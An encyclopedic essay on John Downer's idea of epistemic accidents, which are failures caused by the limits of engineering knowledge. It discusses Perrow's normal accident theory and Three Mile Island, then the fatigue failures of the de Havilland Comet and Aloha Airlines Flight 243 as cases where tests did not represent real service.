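# Epistemic accidents: failures caused by the limits of engineering knowledge

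## Normal accident theory and the accidents it called avoidable

An epistemic accident occurs because a technological assumption proves false even though there were good reasons to hold it. The sociologist John Downer proposed the category in 2010 and 2011. Most of the sociologists, psychologists and political scientists who study technological disasters, such as failures of aircraft, reactors and chemical plants, had assumed that an accident was avoidable if only one thing went wrong. The one prominent theory of unavoidable accidents, the American sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory, covered only accidents in which several things went wrong together. Downer accepted Perrow's theory and added epistemic accidents as a second unavoidable kind.

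### Failures of foresight

Until the late 1970s the causes of technological disasters were almost entirely a matter for engineers. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, credits the British sociologist Barry Turner with changing this. In work published in 1976 and 1978, Turner examined a series of man-made disasters and found that all of them had been preceded by intelligible warnings that, if acted on, would have averted them. He called such events failures of foresight. Why an organisation full of competent people failed to act on a warning is a question for social scientists as much as for engineers. Turner held that the practical obstacles to heeding warnings are often intractable, but disasters preceded by such warnings could still, in principle, have been prevented.

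In 1996 Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, published an influential account of the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* that explained how people come to disregard warning signs. When engineers see a part behave slightly worse than it should and nothing bad follows, they begin to treat the new behaviour as acceptable. The next departure then looks small compared with the last one. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Around the same period, a group at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control to learn what unusually reliable organisations have in common.

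Turner and Vaughan both assume that there was a warning to read, which is hard to check in hindsight. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on Perrow's theory, describes how US safety inspectors declared a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before it released toxic gas. After the release, they returned, judged that the accident had been waiting to happen, and fined the company. The entry also criticizes investigators for blaming the conditions they find at an accident site when nobody visits the plants where the same conditions were present and nothing happened. Some warnings are plain at the time, so this does not refute Turner. But a list of missed warnings compiled after an accident cannot show by itself that anyone could have picked them out from the other oddities of a working plant.

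### Complexity and coupling

Perrow, who taught at Yale, rejected the assumption entirely. His *Normal Accidents* (1984, reissued in 1999) starts from the premise that every part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environment. Engineers know this and install backups and alarms. Perrow was concerned with small failures that interact in a way the designers never considered, and so get past the backups. He called the result a normal accident or, more often, a system accident. Two properties of a system make such accidents likely.

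Interactive complexity is the tendency of separate parts to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or cannot quickly understand. Linear interactions, by contrast, are either part of the expected production sequence or obvious even when unplanned. For example, a crane operator who sees a load about to fall on a boiler did not expect the event but understands it immediately. Perrow treated the difference between complex and linear systems as one of degree. Most interactions in any system are linear, and even a complex system has only a few complex ones.

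One of his examples is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a submerged wreck in the Mississippi near New Orleans. Some charts put the wreck in the wrong place and showed it deeper than it was when the river was low. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, where the heat thinned it, so it flowed faster and reached the seal around a shaft that led into the engine room. There it evaporated into an explosive gas, and a spark ignited it. The crew turned water hoses on the fire, which spread the oil. The cargo could affect the engine room because the two were close together, although no designer had connected them.

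The other property, tight coupling, is a lack of slack. In a tightly coupled system, processes run fast and cannot be delayed, the steps must follow a fixed order, only one method leads to the product, and any substitutes or buffers must be designed in because nobody will have time to improvise them. The two properties vary independently. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because departments affect each other in unexpected ways, yet a dean can replace an absent teacher or put off a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but linear. Perrow rated nuclear plants, chemical plants and aircraft high on both properties. In these systems, complexity keeps the operators from understanding what is happening, and tight coupling takes away the time they would need to work it out.

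"Normal" in this theory means inevitable, not common. Perrow compared these accidents to death, which is normal for everyone but happens to each person only once. He concluded that where a system has both properties and could kill hundreds of people at once, better management will not remove the danger, and society should abandon the system, scale it back, or redesign it to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

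The core of the theory, as Downer (2019) puts it in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, is that a billion-to-one coincidence is to be expected where there are enough opportunities for it. Suppose that a plant has N possible combinations of minor faults that would each cause a disaster, and that each independently has a chance p of occurring over the plant's life. The chance that at least one occurs is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a billion, this is about 63 per cent when N is one billion and about 95 per cent when N is three billion. N can plausibly be this large, since a machine of 50,000 parts contains about 1.25 billion pairs of parts and far more sets of three. An engineer who examines any single combination will rightly dismiss it, even though an accident of some kind is likely.

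This reasoning shows how unavoidable accidents could arise, but not that a particular plant will have one. Most combinations of faults are harmless, and nobody can count the dangerous ones in advance because some will be unanticipated. Real faults are not independent either. Each of the tanker's troubles led to the next through a connection that the crew did not know about. Perrow also cited E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who argued that adding redundant components, the usual defence against shared failures, is a main source of them because it makes a plant more complex. The theory therefore contains two ideas, one about chance and the other about what designers and operators do not know about their own system. Downer's summary emphasises the first, though much of Perrow's own evidence concerns the second.

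### Three Mile Island

The theory grew out of the accident at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. Perrow wrote a paper for the presidential commission on the accident about its organisational aspects, then published *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). A plant of this type has two water circuits. The primary circuit carries heat from the reactor core to the steam generators in water kept under high pressure. The heat then boils water in the secondary circuit, and the steam drives the turbine.

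The accident began at about 4 a.m. in the secondary circuit, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A mechanical or electrical fault kept the main pumps from sending water to the steam generators. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. The core still needed cooling, because fission products keep decaying and giving off heat after a reactor shuts down. The plant had emergency pumps for this, but closed valves blocked both of their lines, as the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) recorded eight days after the accident. According to a *Book Review* of Perrow prepared for a university course, maintenance workers had closed the valves two days earlier, a repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have alerted the operators, and eight minutes passed before anyone noticed.

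Pressure in the primary circuit meanwhile rose, and a relief valve opened to bring it down. The valve should have closed again once the pressure had fallen. It stuck open, and steam poured out through it. The control room instruments showed it as closed, because the indicator light registered only that the signal to close had gone out. (Downer's brief summary of 2010 has this valve failing to open. The difference matters, since the danger came from the water that escaped through it.)

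The operators did not know that the reactor was losing its coolant. They had no gauge for the water level over the core, because designers had thought one unnecessary for a vessel that was always full in normal operation. They judged the level instead from the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the pressure of the primary circuit, and it looked full enough. When falling pressure made the main coolant pumps vibrate, they switched the pumps off. When emergency cooling water had almost filled the pressurizer, which they had been trained to prevent, they cut the flow. Each step was reasonable given the readings they had, but together the steps uncovered the core, and over half of it melted. *Accidents, Normal* credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest of the core. The releases of radioactivity were small, and the NRC reports no detectable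 effects on health.

Perrow counted four failures here: the loss of the cooling pumps, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading indicator light. Three of them had happened before, and the staff could have dealt with any one of the four on its own. The NRC's bulletin listed six failures, including human ones, and the agency still names personnel error as one of the causes. Perrow and the NRC largely agree about what happened with the valves and pumps, but they disagree about how much the operators could have been expected to understand at the time.

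One obvious remedy would be a light that showed the valve's actual position. Downer answers that engineers could prevent this particular accident by building a near-perfect ten-million-dollar safety valve, but could not give every component the same treatment. That seems right, but it limits what the case can prove, because this accident was preventable in its details, while Perrow claims that some accident of the kind was coming. The case is also an imperfect example of a system accident, which in its model form occurs although nobody has done anything seriously wrong. *Accidents, Normal* concedes that the company running the plant did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents.

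### Accidents with a single cause

Perrow contrasted system accidents with what he called component failure accidents, in which one failure leads to others along expected paths. If the wall of a dam gives way, the flooding that follows is easy to understand. Tight coupling may leave no means of stopping the sequence, but the cause is a failed part rather than the way the parts interact.

Component failure accidents are far more common than system accidents, and *Accidents, Normal* classifies them as preventable. It excludes Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and *Challenger* from the class of system accidents because designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes. It gives three reasons why preventable accidents keep happening: owners press for output, investigators with an interest in the result blame the operators rather than the design, and those who take the risks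 can often pass the cost to the public. All three reasons concern institutions and their incentives rather than the limits of what engineers can find out.

Downer reasoned that if a failure with a single technical cause is avoidable in principle, then engineers who test rigorously, inspect thoroughly and measure carefully should never suffer one. That wording is his, and a general statement that component failure accidents "could be prevented" need not cover every case. His reading is still fair to the structure of the theory, because Perrow's division has no place for an accident that has one cause and that good engineering would still have missed. The line between the categories is also less firm than it looks. Perrow discussed accidents caused by a flawed cargo door latch on the DC-10 airliner as normal accidents, but Downer moves them to the other category because the latch was a single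 point of failure.

Perrow recognised that engineers often run processes they only partly understand. He called these transformation processes, which include chemical and nuclear reactions and change materials rather than just joining them as an assembly line does. He wrote of such systems that "we generally know what works, but sometimes do not know why." A false engineering belief played an important part in one accident his book describes. The start-up procedure for a chemical plant's reformer, a furnace in which gases react, was based on the assumption that lowering the fuel gas pressure would directly affect the temperature of the gas leaving the furnace. An engineer from the plant later reported that this did not hold over the whole range of pressures, so an operator who watched only the temperature could easily misjudge how far to reduce the pressure. The engineer added that the failure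 would not have occurred with the knowledge gained since.

Perrow listed this mistake alongside stuck louvers, fan speed and the unexpected effect of an auxiliary boiler. He consistently treated ignorance as one factor among several. *Accidents, Normal* gives "limited understanding" as one of eight traits of complex systems, along with feedback loops and the closeness of parts to one another. It helps to explain why interactions surprise people. Limited understanding contributed even to Three Mile Island, where, according to the entry, the designers had not conceived that pockets of steam could give the operators misleading information. Perrow did not consider that a mistaken belief could cause an accident without any other fault.

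Engineers may test a metal as well as anyone knows how and still be wrong about how it behaves, and a part may fail for this reason alone. Under Perrow's scheme, this is a component failure accident, and somebody should have prevented it. Downer wrote of that claim in 2010, "This claim is wrong." Whether he is right depends on how much a test can establish about a machine in use.

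## Why a test never fully represents the machine in use

In 1954 two de Havilland Comets broke up in the air, although their maker had tested the cabin more severely than any regulation required. The Comet was the first jet airliner in passenger service. One aircraft, G-ALYP, fell into the sea near Elba on 10 January, killing all 35 people aboard. Another, G-ALYY, crashed near Naples on 8 April, killing all 21 aboard.

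Both cabins almost certainly burst because of metal fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loading. Repeated loading can eventually break a part that would easily bear a larger steady load. An airliner's cabin goes through one loading cycle per flight, because the air inside pushes outwards on the skin as the aircraft climbs. The Comet cruised at 35,000 feet or more, about twice as high as other airliners of the time. The pressure difference between the inside and outside of the cabin was 8.25 pounds per square inch, about 50 per cent more than usual. Engineers called this working pressure P.

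### A cabin that passed its fatigue test

British rules required a cabin to withstand 1⅓P without permanent deformation and to have a design strength of 2P. De Havilland designed for 2½P and tested two sections of cabin to 2P. The company and the regulator, the Air Registration Board, believed that a cabin undamaged by 2P would not fail from fatigue at P. Both accepted that tests were imperfect. In describing the company's outlook, the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) states that "every test is to some extent a compromise," because a laboratory can seldom reproduce service conditions completely and engineers often do not know them accurately.

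By 1953 official opinion had begun to favour separate fatigue tests for cabins. De Havilland repeatedly applied the working pressure to its 26-foot front test section. By September the section had survived about 18,000 applications, and the test ended when the skin cracked at the corner of a window. The margin looked ample, because the company expected a Comet to make about 10,000 pressurised flights in its life, and in July no Comet had yet made more than about 800.

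This result later misdirected the search for the cause. After the Elba crash, a committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator ordered modifications to cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested", in the words of the regulator's chairman, Lord Brabazon. The committee worried about fatigue in the wings but not in the cabin. De Havilland's designers still thought the 18,000 cycles had removed any doubt about the cabin. Comets resumed passenger flights on 23 March, and G-ALYY crashed sixteen days later.

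The Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), a government research centre, then put a complete Comet, G-ALYU, in a tank of water. Engineers pumped water into the cabin to reproduce the pressure of each flight and bent the wings to reproduce gusts. The aircraft had already made 1,230 pressurised flights, and its cabin burst after the equivalent of 1,830 more.

| Cabin | Highest earlier pressure | Pressure cycles survived | How it ended |
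|---|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's front test section | 2P | about 18,000 | Crack at a window corner |
| G-ALYU, in service and then the tank | 1⅓P | 3,060 | Burst from an escape hatch |
| G-ALYP, in service | 1⅓P | 1,290 | Broke up near Elba |
| G-ALYY, in service | below 2P | 900 | Broke up near Naples |

Some of this spread was ordinary scatter. Structures built to the same drawings differ slightly in metal thickness and hole finish, and experience suggested that their fatigue lives could vary by a factor of nine or more at high stress. The fatigue lives of the three complete aircraft differ by a factor of about three and a half, which is within that range. Scatter is a much less convincing explanation for the twentyfold gap between 900 and 18,000 cycles.

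The court's main explanation for the section's long life was the earlier test to 2P. At that pressure, the metal at the most highly stressed points, near the corners of the windows, stretched beyond its elastic limit and stayed very slightly longer. When the pressure fell, the surrounding skin sprang back and squeezed the stretched metal. The stress at those points was therefore much lower at working pressure than it would have been in a new cabin, so the 2P test had made the section more resistant to fatigue than any Comet in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls this change cold-working, and its *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* gives it as the main reason for the section's long life. The court was more careful and called it at least a partial explanation.

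The test sections also differed from a real cabin because each was only part of one, and de Havilland had to close the open ends with stiff bulkheads. Neither section had all its windows, and the windows that mattered most were close to a bulkhead, which altered the stress around them. In separate tests, the company had mounted panels containing a window on a rigid steel box. The court's technical assessors could not say whether these arrangements made the structure stronger or weaker.

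De Havilland's chief structural engineer, R. H. T. Harper, told the court he had known that earlier loading might lengthen the section's life, but had thought that 16,000 cycles or more left enough room for the error. The court found this reasonable given what engineers knew at the time. Harper had therefore considered the effect of preloading but misjudged its size, and engineers could have run a fatigue test on a section that had not been preloaded using the methods of 1953.

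Even the RAE's better test omitted some stresses, such as engine vibration and the loads of take-off and landing. The engineers knew that these would all shorten the cabin's life, so they could at least tell that the test overestimated it. P. B. Walker, who led the RAE's structures department, suggested that 3,060 flights in the tank might equal about 2,500 in service.

Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962) later tried to measure the effect of leaving loads out of a test. In *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*, they describe applying pressure alone to another Comet, G-ALYR. It lasted about twice as long as G-ALYU before its first failure, and its cracks grew about a quarter as fast. They concluded that testers should copy flight loads as closely as they could and then allow for "inadequacies of representation". But they had only one aircraft under each kind of loading,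 and the lives of identical cabins can easily differ by a factor of two. The difference in crack growth makes their conclusion plausible, though they admitted that the data were too limited for reliable analysis.

### The story of the square windows

Investigators traced the first fracture in the Elba aircraft to a small window in the roof that covered a radio aerial, and the court thought that it had probably begun at the edge of a bolt hole near one corner. In the tank, G-ALYU's rupture started at an escape hatch. Nobody ever found where the Naples failure began, according to *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, by the safety consultancy Aerossurance. People often blame the Comet crashes on square windows, but the cabin windows were rectangles, 16.6 inches by 14, with corners rounded to a radius of 3 inches, and the Elba aircraft did not fail at any of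 them.

The holes for rivets and bolts mattered as much as the shape of the openings. All sixteen corner cracks on G-ALYR began at rivet holes and none at the edge of an opening, even though the stress was highest at the edge. The general stress at the outer row of rivets was only about half as great, but Atkinson and colleagues estimated that a sharp-edged hole could multiply it locally by about three. The Comet 2 had rounded windows, but its fuselage still cracked from the rivet holes in fatigue tests, according to the University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft*.

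The popular story that blames the windows is still partly right. The court found that the "fundamental cause" was stress around the windows and other openings that was too high for the cabin to have a long life. De Havilland had calculated an average of 28,000 pounds per square inch over two or three inches of skin near the corners. The RAE estimated 43,000 at the edge itself.

Manufacturing defects probably contributed as well. In *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters*, the metallurgist Withey (2019) examined a replica of the Elba fracture and identified a probable starter crack that extended about 1.5 millimetres from the bolt hole. Using a modern equation for crack growth, he calculated that the aircraft would last 1,272 flights. It actually lasted 1,290. The method is not precise enough to justify such close agreement, because he had to estimate the alloy's properties from a handful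 of cracks in the tank tests. However, his calculation does show that a small defect in highly stressed skin could have destroyed the aircraft that early. De Havilland's test section also cracked from a small defect in the skin, but only after about 18,000 cycles.

### The problem of relevance

The Comet's designers had run into what some philosophers call the problem of relevance, the difficulty of knowing whether a test matches real use in every respect that matters. Downer distinguishes tests that exclude real-world conditions from tests that try to reproduce them. A laboratory that compares the strength of two metals excludes moisture, impurities and anything else that might distort the comparison. A safety test has to include whatever could affect the machine in service, except the danger to people. Both kinds of test depend on the testers knowing which factors matter.

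He argues that testers can never be sure a test represents the machine in use, because it must resemble service in every way that affects the result. A test and a flight can differ in an unlimited number of ways, including the history of the specimen, the stiffness of its supports, the salt in the air and the time between one load and the next. Testers can control only a finite number of these, and they choose which ones based on what they already believe about how the machine works. Those beliefs may include the theory that the test is meant to check. Testers could examine their choice with a further experiment, but they would have to make assumptions about what to control in that one too.

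Most of the unlimited differences between a test and real use, such as the day of the week, obviously do not matter. But a test can still mislead engineers if they overlook one important difference or give it too little weight, as they did with the preloading.

The circularity is also only partial. The physics of a pressure gauge has little to do with fatigue, so engineers can rely on the gauge without assuming anything about how long a cabin will last. The danger is greatest when a test depends on the same understanding it is meant to check. De Havilland believed that a static test to 2P gave assurance against fatigue. It then tested for fatigue on a section it had already loaded to 2P, and the same misunderstanding of the metal at the window corners affected both the design and the test.

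Downer gives an example from biology. In the 1990s a company altered a common soil bacterium so that it would turn plant waste into alcohol. According to Elaine Ingham, whose group later studied the bacterium in Oregon, the initial safety tests used sterile soil. When her group added the bacterium to soil containing living organisms, the wheat growing there died within two weeks. Other scientists disputed her account of how close regulators had come to permitting field trials. Even so, a test in sterile soil could not have detected harm that arose through other soil organisms.

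### Finitism, the Duhem-Quine problem and the experimenter's regress

Philosophers and sociologists had described related difficulties well before Downer applied them to accidents. Finitism, the view that no finite body of evidence or rules fully settles what is true of new cases, goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work on following rules. A pupil who has learned to "add two" from examples up to 1,000 might continue with 1,004 and 1,008 and sincerely think this is the same procedure. The examples alone do not rule it out. The historian Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists, too, learn from worked examples and extend them to new problems by judging what is similar. The sociologist David Bloor concluded that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs in the same way, because the two can look exactly alike to the people who hold them.

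The Comet's builders extended a rule in this manner. When the skin of an aircraft cracked during manufacture, the usual practice was to drill a small hole at each end of the crack to stop it spreading. This worked well where stresses were low. Workers found three cracks in the reinforcing plates around the roof windows of G-ALYP and drilled them in the normal way, with the approval of the design department. The stress there was in fact high, so the treatment was unsuitable. No number of earlier successes could tell the engineers whether these cracks were of the same kind. (The court thought it more likely that the fatal fracture began elsewhere, at the bolt hole.)

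The Duhem-Quine problem, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine, is that nobody can test a hypothesis on its own, because every prediction also depends on other assumptions, such as those about the instruments and the conditions. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions must be wrong, but the failure doesn't show which.

De Havilland and the RAE had a dispute of this form. The company rejected the RAE's estimate that the stress at P was 43,000 pounds per square inch. It argued that the stress at 2P would then have been 86,000, about 30 per cent more than the alloy could bear, yet the test section had survived 2P. This argument assumed that stress rises in proportion to pressure, so logic alone could not show whether the estimate or the assumption was wrong. The court's assessors rejected the assumption, because metal that stretches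 permanently relieves the stress at its most heavily loaded points. Their evidence also included separate calculations by the RAE's director, Arnold Hall, which supported the estimate.

Harry Collins, a British sociologist, described the experimenter's regress in 1985 after studying physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. They could tell whether a detector worked only by seeing whether it gave the right result. But the right result depended on whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, and they needed a working detector to find that out. Collins argued that scientists escape this circle by negotiation and persuasion, because no experiment alone can end it.

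After the tank test, engineers had two fatigue lives for the Comet's cabin, about 18,000 cycles and about 3,000, and to judge which test was sound they needed to know roughly how long a cabin really lasted. Walter Tye, the chief technical officer of the Air Registration Board, was not fully convinced even by the second figure, because he thought it improbable that two aircraft would fail from fatigue at about 1,000 flights if a typical life was 3,000. The investigators also had the piece of roof with the aerial windows, which an Italian fishing boat had brought up, and experts found signs of fatigue at the bolt hole. Engineers often have a way out of the regress that Collins's physicists lacked, because a machine in service eventually fails or keeps working, but for the Comet that evidence came only after the deaths the test should have prevented.

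### Engineers' own doubts about tests

Sociologists who studied working engineers found that the engineers routinely argue about how well tests represent real use. In 1988 Brian Wynne wrote that behind the public image of rule-following, "experts are operating with far greater levels of ambiguity" and have to make uncertain judgements in unclear situations. Trevor Pinch argued in 1993 that a test result bears on real use only if people accept that the test and real use are similar enough, and that others can dispute this judgement. Downer concludes that a test cannot settle how a technology will work.

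According to Donald MacKenzie's 1990 history of missile guidance, the United States tested the accuracy of its long-range missiles by firing them from California to Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific. In a war they would have flown north, over regions where nobody had tested them. Downer (2017) reports in *The Aviation Paradox* that engineers who worked on the tests were privately sceptical about extrapolating from them because they knew how many assumptions were involved. MacKenzie and Collins both noticed that people further from the work tend to be more confident in its results. The engineers' doubts show that the published accuracy figures depended on judgements outsiders could not see, though not that the missiles would have missed.

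Downer published a study of bird strikes in 2007. Before regulators approve a new jet engine, its maker has to fire dead birds into it from a gun while it is running. The engineers and regulators he studied disagreed about what would make this realistic, including how many birds to use, how heavy they should be, how fast they should travel and whether artificial birds could replace real ones. They disagreed partly because making the test more realistic can make it less standardized. Using a standard bird at a standard speed allows a fair comparison between engines and lets other laboratories repeat the test, but real flocks vary, and a closer imitation of one would be harder to repeat.

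These studies are good evidence that the relevance of tests is a practical problem for engineers as well as a philosophical one, but weaker evidence of how much it matters. A dispute over the weight of the bird used in an engine test does not show that any approved engine is unsafe, and none of the studies measured how often a disputed test turned out to be misleading.

### The objection that engineering works

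The aeronautical engineer and historian Walter Vincenti argued in 1990 that engineers look for what is useful rather than what is true, so philosophical doubts about proof rarely trouble them. The historian Edward Constant similarly wrote in 1999 that "most of our stuff works most of the time." For example, a rough theory of steel is enough to build a bridge that stands, provided the safety margin is generous.

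Downer accepts that this is true of most engineering, but replies that extreme reliability is different because claiming it means claiming to be almost certain that something will not happen. Suppose that engineers calculate a rate of one failure per billion hours, but there is one chance in a thousand that a basic assumption is false and the true rate is one per 100,000 hours. The average rate is then about eleven failures per billion hours. Most engineers would be delighted to be 99.9 per cent sure of an assumption, yet here the remaining 0.1 per cent of doubt accounts for about ten of those eleven failures.

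The reply is convincing for claims of that kind, but it does not fit the Comet neatly. By the time of the Naples crash, Comets had flown almost 25,000 hours and had broken up from fatigue about once every 12,500 hours. De Havilland had overestimated the life of the cabin many times over, rather than missing a one-in-a-billion event. An unrepresentative test can therefore mislead engineers even about ordinary levels of reliability when they are going beyond previous experience, as the court said of the Comet.

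Later events support Constant. In 1956 British rules began to require fatigue tests on a complete cabin that had not already been used for strength tests. The redesigned Comet 4 entered service in 1958, and it and its variants flew about 1.7 million hours. Engineers had found one way their test was unrepresentative and corrected it. They could not have learned from the episode every other way a fatigue test might mislead them, and Boeing's later tests of the 737 fuselage were unrepresentative in a different way.

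None of this makes all engineering claims equally doubtful. Downer accepts that there are truths about the world, but denies that people have direct access to them, unfiltered by theory and preconception. He also grants that many engineering calculations, such as those for the strength of steel in a bridge, deserve great trust. The general argument applies equally to these calculations and to de Havilland's fatigue test, so it gives no reason to trust the calculations more. The reasons lie in particulars such as the size of the safety margin, how close the new design is to older ones and how many years those have been in use. For the same reason, the argument cannot show by itself that any particular accident was unavoidable. That depends on what engineers believed about the machine beforehand and how good their reasons were.

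## Aloha Airlines Flight 243: what was believed, what was reported and how the fuselage failed

Downer built his case on an accident that happened over Hawaii on 28 April 1988. Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 carrying 95 people, left Hilo for Honolulu at 13:25. Twenty-one minutes later, as the aircraft levelled off at 24,000 feet, about 18 feet of the cabin's roof and upper walls tore away. The escaping air swept a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, out of the cabin. The captain looked back, saw blue sky where the first-class ceiling had been, and began an emergency descent to Maui. The aircraft landed at 13:58. Lansing was the only person who died, and eight others were seriously injured.

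The aircraft, N73711, was 19 years old. According to the FAA's *Aloha Airlines Flight 243, N73711*, it had made 89,680 flights in 35,496 hours, an average of about 24 minutes each. Only one other 737 had made more flights. Boeing had tested the design for many more flights than either aircraft had made, and its engineers believed that even a large tear in the cabin would end safely. Boeing, Aloha and the FAA also knew that the joints of the early 737s corroded and cracked.

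### How the joint carried the load

An airliner's fuselage is a tube of thin aluminium sheets over a skeleton of ring-shaped frames and lengthwise beams called stringers. On the 737 the frames are about 20 inches apart. Where two sheets meet along the length of the cabin, the upper one overlaps the lower by about three inches, and three rows of rivets run through both. Engineers call this seam a lap joint and name it after the stringer it follows, so S-10L is the joint along stringer 10 on the left side.

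The first 291 aircraft, including N73711 (number 152), also had a layer of glue between the sheets. Boeing intended the glue, rather than the rivets, to transfer the load between them, because glue spreads the load over the whole overlap while rivets concentrate it at their holes. Hashmi, in *Revisiting Aloha Airline Flight 243*, summarises the reasoning from the official accident report: bonded joints were lighter and cheaper than thick riveted skins, and the rivet holes would not shorten the fuselage's life as long as the glue carried the load.

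The size of the load follows from simple geometry. Imagine cutting a cabin of length L in half from end to end. If the air inside exceeds the pressure outside by p, and the cabin's radius is r, the air pushes the halves apart with a force of p × 2r × L. The skin resists this force along two cut edges, each with an area of t × L, where t is its thickness. Dividing the force by the total area gives the hoop stress, the tension around the circumference:

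σ = pr/t

The 737's maximum pressure difference was 7.5 pounds per square inch, and its skin was 0.036 inches thick. Boeing later built a test rig with a radius of 74 inches to represent its narrow-body airliners. Using that radius, the hoop stress, which acts around the circumference, is 7.5 × 74 / 0.036, or about 15,400 pounds per square inch. On every flight at full pressure, each inch of a lap joint transferred about 555 pounds (7.5 × 74) from one sheet to the other. These are upper estimates of the average, since the frames take some of the load, but the stress beside a rivet hole is much higher than the average. The stress along the length of a closed tube is only half the hoop stress, so cracks tend to grow lengthwise, parallel to the rows of rivets.

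The glue was difficult to apply. It was an epoxy, carried on woven cloth, that set at room temperature, so workers had to keep it in dry ice until shortly before use. If they applied it too cold, moisture condensed on it and spoiled the bond. If it warmed too early, it began to set before the sheets were joined. Even with good timing, Downer notes, the epoxy tended to bond to the oxide on the aluminium's surface rather than to the metal itself. This left some spots weakly bonded and others not bonded at all. Water seeped into these gaps and corroded the metal, which loosened more of the bond.

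Once the glue failed, the rivets carried the load. Their heads sat in cone-shaped recesses, flush with the outside of the aircraft. Because the skin was thin, each recess went through the whole outer sheet and left a sharp rim, which engineers call a knife edge. Fatigue cracks began at these rims, mainly in the top row of rivets.

Multiple site damage endangered the aircraft, though one short crack at one hole would not have. In this kind of damage, many holes in a row have cracks, each perhaps too small to see. As the cracks lengthen, the strips of sound metal between them shrink until one breaks and its load shifts to the next. The cracks can then join very quickly into a single long one.

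After the accident the FAA paid for a laboratory study of how such damage forms. Mayville and Sigelmann (1993), in *A Laboratory Study of Multiple Site Damage in Fuselage Lap Splices*, repeatedly stretched flat riveted panels, to a stress of 16,000 pounds per square inch in their baseline tests. Multiple site damage appeared in almost every design with flush rivets. Higher stress greatly shortened the panels' lives and made the cracks more uniform. The knife edge was only part of the explanation, because doubling the thickness of the skin from 0.040 to 0.080 inches made the panels last less than twice as long. Replacing the top row with larger rivets whose heads stood above the surface made them last at least four to five times as long, even when the researchers deliberately left cracks reaching beyond the new holes. The panels may have lasted about twice as long as a real fuselage would,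 so their absolute lives are less reliable than the comparisons between them. The study suggests that poor glue and thin skin hastened a kind of cracking to which flush-riveted joints were generally prone.

### Why Boeing expected a tear to end safely

Boeing designed the 737 to tolerate cracks in its joints. The FAA's *Maintenance Inspection Notes for Boeing B-737 Series Aircraft* (1973) describe a structure with several paths for every load, so that the failure of any one element would not make the whole component fail. In the cabin, tear straps provided this protection. These were bands of extra metal that ran around the fuselage every ten inches. Boeing made them by bonding a second sheet to the inside of the skin and dissolving most of it with chemicals, which left a waffle-like grid.

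Engineers expected a crack running along the cabin to turn when it reached a strap and travel around the fuselage. The skin would then fold outwards in a flap and release the air, and the falling pressure would reduce the force driving the crack. The crew would know at once that something was wrong, and the rest of the fuselage would hold. Boeing called this "flapping", and designed the 737 to survive a crack of up to 40 inches, the length of two frame spacings. According to Downer, the limit came from an estimate of the worst damage that a broken engine blade could do if it flew into the cabin. Such a blade would cut a single long slot in otherwise sound metal.

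The tests imitated the same kind of damage. In *Performance of Fuselage Pressure Structure*, a review of Boeing's own work, Maclin writes that the company began these tests in the 1950s with the 707, its first pressurised jet airliner. Engineers built large curved panels shaped like the roof of a Quonset hut, put them under pressure, and cut them with saws and guillotine blades. Some early designs burst, and Boeing rejected them. Because the 737 had a thinner skin, Boeing tested it separately, using two 12-inch blades that struck on either side of a frame. The plotted results include one total failure, but Maclin concluded that the design could safely tolerate cracks often as long as 40 inches.

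Boeing also had some evidence about natural cracking from one fatigue test of a complete 707 fuselage. Cracks formed at many fasteners in neighbouring bays, the stretches of skin between frames. They joined up within one bay and the skin flapped safely. In the NASA paper *Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes*, Poe (1993) says that the design of the fuselage that failed in 1988 did not originally take such multi-site damage into account. Boeing had not established how much cracking the straps could withstand. Maclin acknowledges that when the company returned to the question in the 1980s, its engineers were uncertain what would happen if the cracks were more severe than those in the 707.

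The other main evidence was a fatigue test of a representative half-section of the 737's fuselage. The FAA did not require such a test, but Boeing put the section through 150,000 pressure cycles, twice the aircraft's design economic life of 75,000 flights. No fatigue cracks appeared. N73711 failed after about 60 per cent as many cycles, not all of them at full pressure.

| | Boeing's test section | N73711 |
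|---|---|---|
| Pressure cycles | 150,000 | 89,680 flights, some below full pressure |
| Glue in the joints | Probably sound at the start | Loose along the whole of a sample from joint S-4R |
| Surroundings | A test on the ground | 19 years, mostly on short flights through salty sea air |
| Fatigue cracks | None | Many, in more than one joint |

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the accident, suggested in its *Safety Recommendation* (1989), a letter to the FAA, that the test section had probably not cracked because its bonds were good to begin with. The durability of the glue seemed to determine when multiple site damage began, and repeatedly pressurizing a well-made section over a short period did little to test that durability. Boeing's test missed the weakness because it reproduced the pressure of thousands of flights without the corrosion that built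 up between them. De Havilland's test of the Comet had also missed a weakness, in that case because earlier loading had strengthened the metal.

According to the FAA's account, several tests and the fleet's service history also appeared to confirm Boeing's belief that a rupture would end in safe flapping. This experience came largely from aircraft that were younger or had sounder joints than N73711, and it could not show what the straps would do in a fuselage with long rows of cracked holes.

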